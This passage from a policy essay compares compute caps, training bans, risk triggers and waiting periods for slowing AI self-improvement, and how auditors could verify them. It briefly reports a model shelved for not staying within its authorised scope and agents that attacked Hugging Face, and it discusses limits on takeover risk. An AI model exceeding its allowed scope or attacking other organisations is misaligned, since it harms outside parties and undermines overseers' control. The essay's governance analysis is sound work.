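OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a model from customers restricts serving, but it does not by itself stop the company from using the model for its own research, the activity a limit on development would most need to cover.

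### Whether outsiders could check the pauses

The public evidence that these pauses happened is mainly the companies' own statements. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but they studied how the agents behaved. Anthropic's chief executive proposed embedded evaluators only in September, after the August pauses had begun. An evaluator with access to the system that assigns jobs to chips could have listed the reinforcement learning runs before each pause and then checked that they had stopped.

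Someone outside the building would have had much more difficulty. If OpenAI moved chips from a paused run to another experiment, the data centre's power use might hardly have changed. A power meter could perhaps have detected that large synchronised training had stopped, but OpenAI had not promised to stop all training in August, so any remaining training might have been allowed. To check the September pause, an inspector would have needed to know whether each model was using tools, which depends on the content of the work.

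In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. A company could use a similar tool to show that it was still serving the same model during a pause, but the tool would not show what the company's other chips were doing. According to Sacra, Anthropic has no plans to deploy FlashProve.

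The companies also had their own reasons to keep these promises, since an agent that attacked another organisation during a pause would have caused them legal trouble and embarrassment. Under a general limit on development, however, a company that quietly breaks the limit may gain an advantage over competitors that comply. Anthropic and OpenAI probably did stop the work they said they had stopped, but this is weak evidence of how they would behave under such a limit.

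Financial accounts would not reveal a broken promise. If a company takes 20% of its chips off development for two weeks, its compute expense stays the same because it still has to pay for the chips. Even in a record of chip-hours, the change is only about 3% of the total for a 13-week quarter, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary variation. In the two-weekly accounts that Dean and Larsen propose, the development share would fall by the full 20 percentage points, and an auditor could then check whether the chips were idle, serving customers or doing research under another name.

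## Rules that would restrict development and leave services running

In these pauses, the companies chose what to stop and for how long. A lasting rule would have to specify both in advance, including for companies that would rather continue. The main proposals use five kinds of rule, and each requires drawing the line between maintenance and development in a different place.

| Rule | What a company may still do | What an auditor has to classify | What a wrong classification costs |
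|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on development's share of compute | Serve customers, and develop within the share | Every large job, by purpose | A little too much or too little development |
| Cap on the amount of development compute | Serve customers, and develop within a fixed number of chip-hours | Every large job, by purpose | The same, but errors matter more as the company grows |
| Ban on training above a threshold | Serve customers, and train on a small scale | Which operations belong to one run | A prohibited repair or a permitted successor |
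| Reallocation once risk passes a threshold | Anything, until then | The riskiest research, after the trigger | A late or needless restriction |
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | Train, and do research with older models | Each internal use of a new model | Some days or weeks of faster research |

### A cap on the share

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. This is a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving their successors, so progress keeps accelerating. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use that time to prepare a more durable regime, such as an international agreement.

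The length of the delay depends on how fast companies add chips and how much progress depends on compute. OpenAI's reported capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, uses 66 of them for development, and keeps tripling its total.

| Months after the cap starts | Total compute | Development without a cap (66%) | Development with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
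| 0 | 100 | 66 | 15 |
| 12 | 300 | 198 | 45 |
| 16 | 433 | 286 | 65 |
| 24 | 900 | 594 | 135 |

Capped development compute returns to its old level when 15 × 3^t = 66, which gives:

t = ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.35 years, or about 16 months

A company that came under the cap in January 2027 would therefore have as much development compute in May 2028 as it had at the start. Without the cap, it would have more than four times as much. Its development compute would still grow as fast as before, but it would always be about 16 months behind where it would otherwise have been.

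Slower growth makes the lag longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the lag would be about 23 months. Epoch also expects every tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to the time between starting a project and using it, so growth may slow further.

A lag in compute doesn't translate directly into a delay in capability. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, cutting development compute from 66 units to 15 would slow the explosion by a factor of 2.8. Suppose the explosion begins on the day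 the cap starts and would otherwise take a year, with total compute tripling. Under the cap it would take about 1.9 years, a delay of eleven months. That is close to Dean and Larsen's figure but doesn't independently support it, because they published their estimate through the same group.

The model in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, sets the growth rate of software efficiency equal to research effort divided by a difficulty term, which rises as researchers use up the easier ideas. It leaves out the possibility that a company will have to start again from scratch with a new design, which would be much harder with less compute. For this reason, according to the post, a real tenfold cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model predicts.

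The AI Futures Project objects instead that a constant percentage provides most of the extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. It would rather have the time later, when the risks are greater and the systems can help more with safety research. Its own allocation is stricter than 15%, with companies using at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The group assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

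A share cap also rewards a company for adding compute of any kind. If it installs 100,000 more chips to serve customers, its development allowance rises by 15,000 chips. A company could give away services on cheap hardware to increase its total. Converting chips to H100-equivalents reduces the benefit of using slow ones but doesn't remove the incentive to add compute.

### A cap on the amount

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research and development compute as the first of several layers of restriction. It argues that taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training are unattractive on their own because each has significant downsides.

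Under an absolute cap of 15 units, the company in the example would never get back to 66. But those 15 units would be only 5% of its compute after one year and 1.7% after two. If auditors could measure development only to within 6% of total compute, their margin of error after one year would be 18 units, which is more than the cap itself. An absolute cap therefore becomes harder to check as a company grows, though a share cap would permit more development.

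An absolute cap also affects large and small companies differently. If the limit were 50,000 H100-equivalents, a company with 1.7 million could use only 3% of them for development, while a company with 100,000 could use half. Smaller competitors would catch up, which some regulators might welcome, but they would then have more frontier companies to watch.

The AI Futures Project's longer-term plan is for the United States and China to pause software progress from about 2030 while continuing to build data centres. Total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033. Forethought's objection, also relevant here, is that if the deal then collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year could be over in about two weeks.

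The same danger exists on a smaller scale under a cap, because a company can quickly move chips from customers to research. If a company's total compute tripled each year for two years, lifting a 15% share cap could let it go from 135 units of development compute to 594, or 4.4 times as much. Under an absolute cap fixed at 15 units, the increase would be about 40 times. By an estimate Forethought cites, progress would become about 2.8 times faster in the first case and 13 times faster in the second. A regulator could avoid this jump by raising the absolute cap in steps when it ended the restriction, but that works only if the restriction ends in an orderly way.

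### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models. That limit is about a quarter of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so the ban would cover the pre-training of any new frontier model, whatever counting rule the parties chose.

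Whether rollouts count toward the compute total can determine whether a large repair is allowed. A refusal fix that takes 300 chip-hours uses about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, too little to require monitoring. The security update from earlier sections uses about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if rollouts count, so the agreement would prohibit it. If only the steps that change weights count, and the company trains on one rollout in twenty, the update uses roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP and may proceed under monitoring. With rollouts included, the company could use the 5,000 chips for less than six days before reaching the limit.

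With a training threshold, inspectors can mostly ignore purpose, because they don't have to ask why a company wants to exceed it. But many smaller runs, better tools and AI agents can also improve a model, so MIRI's draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence. To enforce that prohibition, inspectors would again have to judge what a piece of work was for. Those judgments would matter much more than under a cap, because the permitted amount of such research is zero.

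### Reallocation after a warning

Under IFP's proposed reallocation, the government would specify which research activities could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would get incentives to move compute and staff to other work. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

This "if-then" approach could attract even people who doubt that AI can greatly accelerate research, since they would expect the restrictions never to apply. The evidence is still mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show a faster trend with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

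The idea has a precedent in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*. In their scheme, a developer tests each model for dangerous capabilities and pauses certain work if one fails. The developer then notifies others, which pause related work until they have adequate safeguards.

The AI Futures Project proposes eventually limiting risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period would lead to an AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. The group's illustrative limit is about 1% per month, which it calls "enormously high". A company could meet such a limit by slowing down, but also by using safer methods, monitoring its agents better or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

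Under a risk limit, assessors could approve a security update because it made the company safer, without anyone having to decide whether it was maintenance or development. But assessors would have much less to measure than an auditor who counts chip-hours, and companies would press them for favourable estimates. The AI Futures Project also points out that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute limit applies equally to all companies.

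Waiting for a trigger also leaves less time to agree on definitions. If a regulator began asking companies how they divided their compute only after a threshold was crossed, it would have no earlier accounts to compare with the new ones.

### A waiting period for new models

One rule would let a company train a new model at any time but make it wait before using that model to improve future ones. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of about nine months. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed a shorter one in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı.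 Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report, adds that he would allow narrow exemptions for safety and alignment testing.

The wait limits how often a model can help build its successor. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would allow at most four a year, and a nine-month wait at most four in three years.

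The rule has less effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, because researchers can keep using the old one. If a new model would make research 20% faster, using the old one for 14 more days sets the company back 2.3 days, and a 90-day wait sets it back 15 days. If the new model would triple the speed, the same waits set it back about 9 and 60 days. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since people who doubt that progress will accelerate have little reason to object. It also expects companies to release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give outsiders more time to respond.

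An auditor would have to check internal use of only the newest models, and only during the waiting period. If the auditor missed a week of prohibited use, the company would gain at most a week. But the rule has to define a new model, which again requires the identity test. A company that updates its model every month might claim that it is still using the old one. The waiting period should therefore apply to each updated version, unless tests show that it is no better at AI research than the version it replaces.

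A waiting period does not limit compute, so it does not slow human researchers or older models. It works better as an addition to a cap than as a replacement.

### Positions on pacing

The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies when Zvi reported on it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and IFP later counted more than 1,300. Zvi stresses that the letter asks for preparation and does not call for a slowdown now, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to a particular cap or ban.

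IFP examined the letter's three claims. It found empirical support, though with much uncertainty, for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. It could neither confirm nor rule out the claims that automation would pose serious risks and that the option to slow down is a good response. It recommends policies that would be worthwhile even if the risks turned out to be small, would not slow the spread of existing AI, and would not put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

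In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in September by calling for slower improvement in capabilities. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his second essay called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He opposed a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Besides the waiting period, he would let authorities stop the training or use of very capable models that fail safety standards, according to NTV.

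Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, his main objection to a pause is about enforcement, and better verification could address it. If he would still oppose it, his disagreement with MIRI is about whether anyone can build such systems safely, which compute accounting can't settle.

Others consider Amodei's proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The two governments whose cooperation matters most have both opposed any slowdown. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but President Trump rejected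 a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

### Objections and replies

Any limit on compute becomes less effective if companies learn to do more with less. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of training compute by about 3.5 each year. If algorithms kept improving at that rate and total compute tripled each year, the company in the example would regain its previous level of effective compute in less than eight months under the 15% share cap. Under an absolute cap, it would take about 14 months.

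These figures probably overstate the problem, because a cap also limits the experiments that lead to better algorithms. How much that matters is disputed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that software improvements alone could cause runaway progress, but concludes that a shortage probably wouldn't stop such progress until a late stage. If Forethought is right, a cap on development compute will delay progress less than its supporters hope. A regulator could respond by lowering the cap when capability scores rise faster than expected.

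Another objection is that customers pay for development, so a rule that leaves services running also leaves development's funding in place. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, almost seven times what it spent on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware. It also told investors that demand exceeded its available compute, so it could probably sell some of the capacity that a cap took away from research. The cap would then cost the company less, which makes the rule easier to accept. But the company could spend the extra revenue on chips, and under a share cap, 15% of those would be available for development. An absolute cap would not rise with the number of chips the company owned.

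Engineers also learn what to improve by running services, but they would need compute to act on most of what they learned, even if the rules allowed training on customer data.

Strict rules could also delay security fixes, though the effect differs greatly between designs. Under a 15% cap, the large security update would use about 8% of the 100,000-chip company's allowance for 90 days, while MIRI's ban could prohibit it. A waiting period would not affect the update as long as the company used an older model to prepare it or qualified for the safety exemption.

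Deployed models can do research, which weakens any rule aimed only at training. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI assistance doubled the value of each unit of development compute, the company limited to 15 units would get as much from them as it used to get from 30, which is still less than half of its earlier 66. If the value doubled again, the cap would have almost no effect. Combining the cap with a waiting period would slow that second doubling. Neither rule would stop another company from renting a frontier model to do research on its own chips, so the rules would have to cover every company with enough compute to train a competitive model.

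A domestic rule also can't bind foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal algorithms or weights. The United States would then lose less of any lead it has, but might still lose some. It can also restrict its rivals' supply of chips. In November it began to require licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and that the rule is worth roughly six months of lead. ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce the rule. Even if it does, six months is only half the delay that Dean and Larsen hope to get from their cap.

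Antitrust law is a problem for voluntary agreements between companies. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to develop new models more slowly could look like such a limit. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while they wait for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

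Companies can avoid most of the antitrust difficulty by acting alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, or by following a law that imposes the same limit on everyone. Acting alone is a weak measure when competitors carry on, and passing a law takes time. Published compute accounts could help companies that act alone by showing them whether their competitors were also slowing down. But the accounts could raise a new antitrust concern if they revealed enough about each company's plans to help competitors coordinate without an explicit agreement. An independent auditor could reduce that risk by keeping the job records confidential and publishing only broad totals.

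### What to do with doubtful work

An unclear boundary between upkeep and development causes fewer problems under a cap than under a ban. Misclassifying one job changes the total under a cap slightly, but under a ban it decides whether a repair is legal. A cap handles this best if it covers everything except serving outside customers, running misuse classifiers and verified idle time. Repairs, safety research and work on successors would then share one allowance, and an auditor wouldn't have to separate them. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for customers works similarly.

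The line would then depend mainly on who received the output. An auditor can check that against payments and customer records, which are much better evidence than a researcher's description of an experiment. The rule would still need the AI Futures Project's restrictions on customer data and its reserved share for published safety research.

Suppose the allowance starts at 20% of the 100,000-chip company's capacity. If the company's total compute triples each year, the regulator could keep that growth from undoing the limit by letting the allowance grow by only half each year. The allowance would then fall to 10% of the company's compute after one year and 5% after two. An auditor would need increasingly accurate figures for the share of compute serving customers and for idle time, but not for the purpose of each experiment.

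To keep companies near their limit from postponing urgent security work, the regulator could set aside another 2% for it, about 4.3 million chip-hours in 90 days. A company could start a repair at once and justify it afterwards. The reserve would cover the large security update, but not a second one in the same quarter. If the company spent the whole reserve on disguised development, it would exceed its allowance by a tenth. That error is tolerable because the company would never have to wait to close a security hole.

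The regulator could also return chip-hours to the main allowance when work turned out to be maintenance. The company would count a doubtful job in full against the allowance when it ran, and keep the resulting data in storage that its training systems couldn't read. After 90 days, an auditor would compare the updated model with the previous version and check that nobody had used the data for another model. If capability had not risen beyond an agreed margin and the company then deleted the data, it would get the chip-hours back. The security update would fail this check because it improved the model's programming. A fix to the model's refusals that left its other abilities unchanged would pass. The company would have to produce the evidence, since it knows most about what the work was for.
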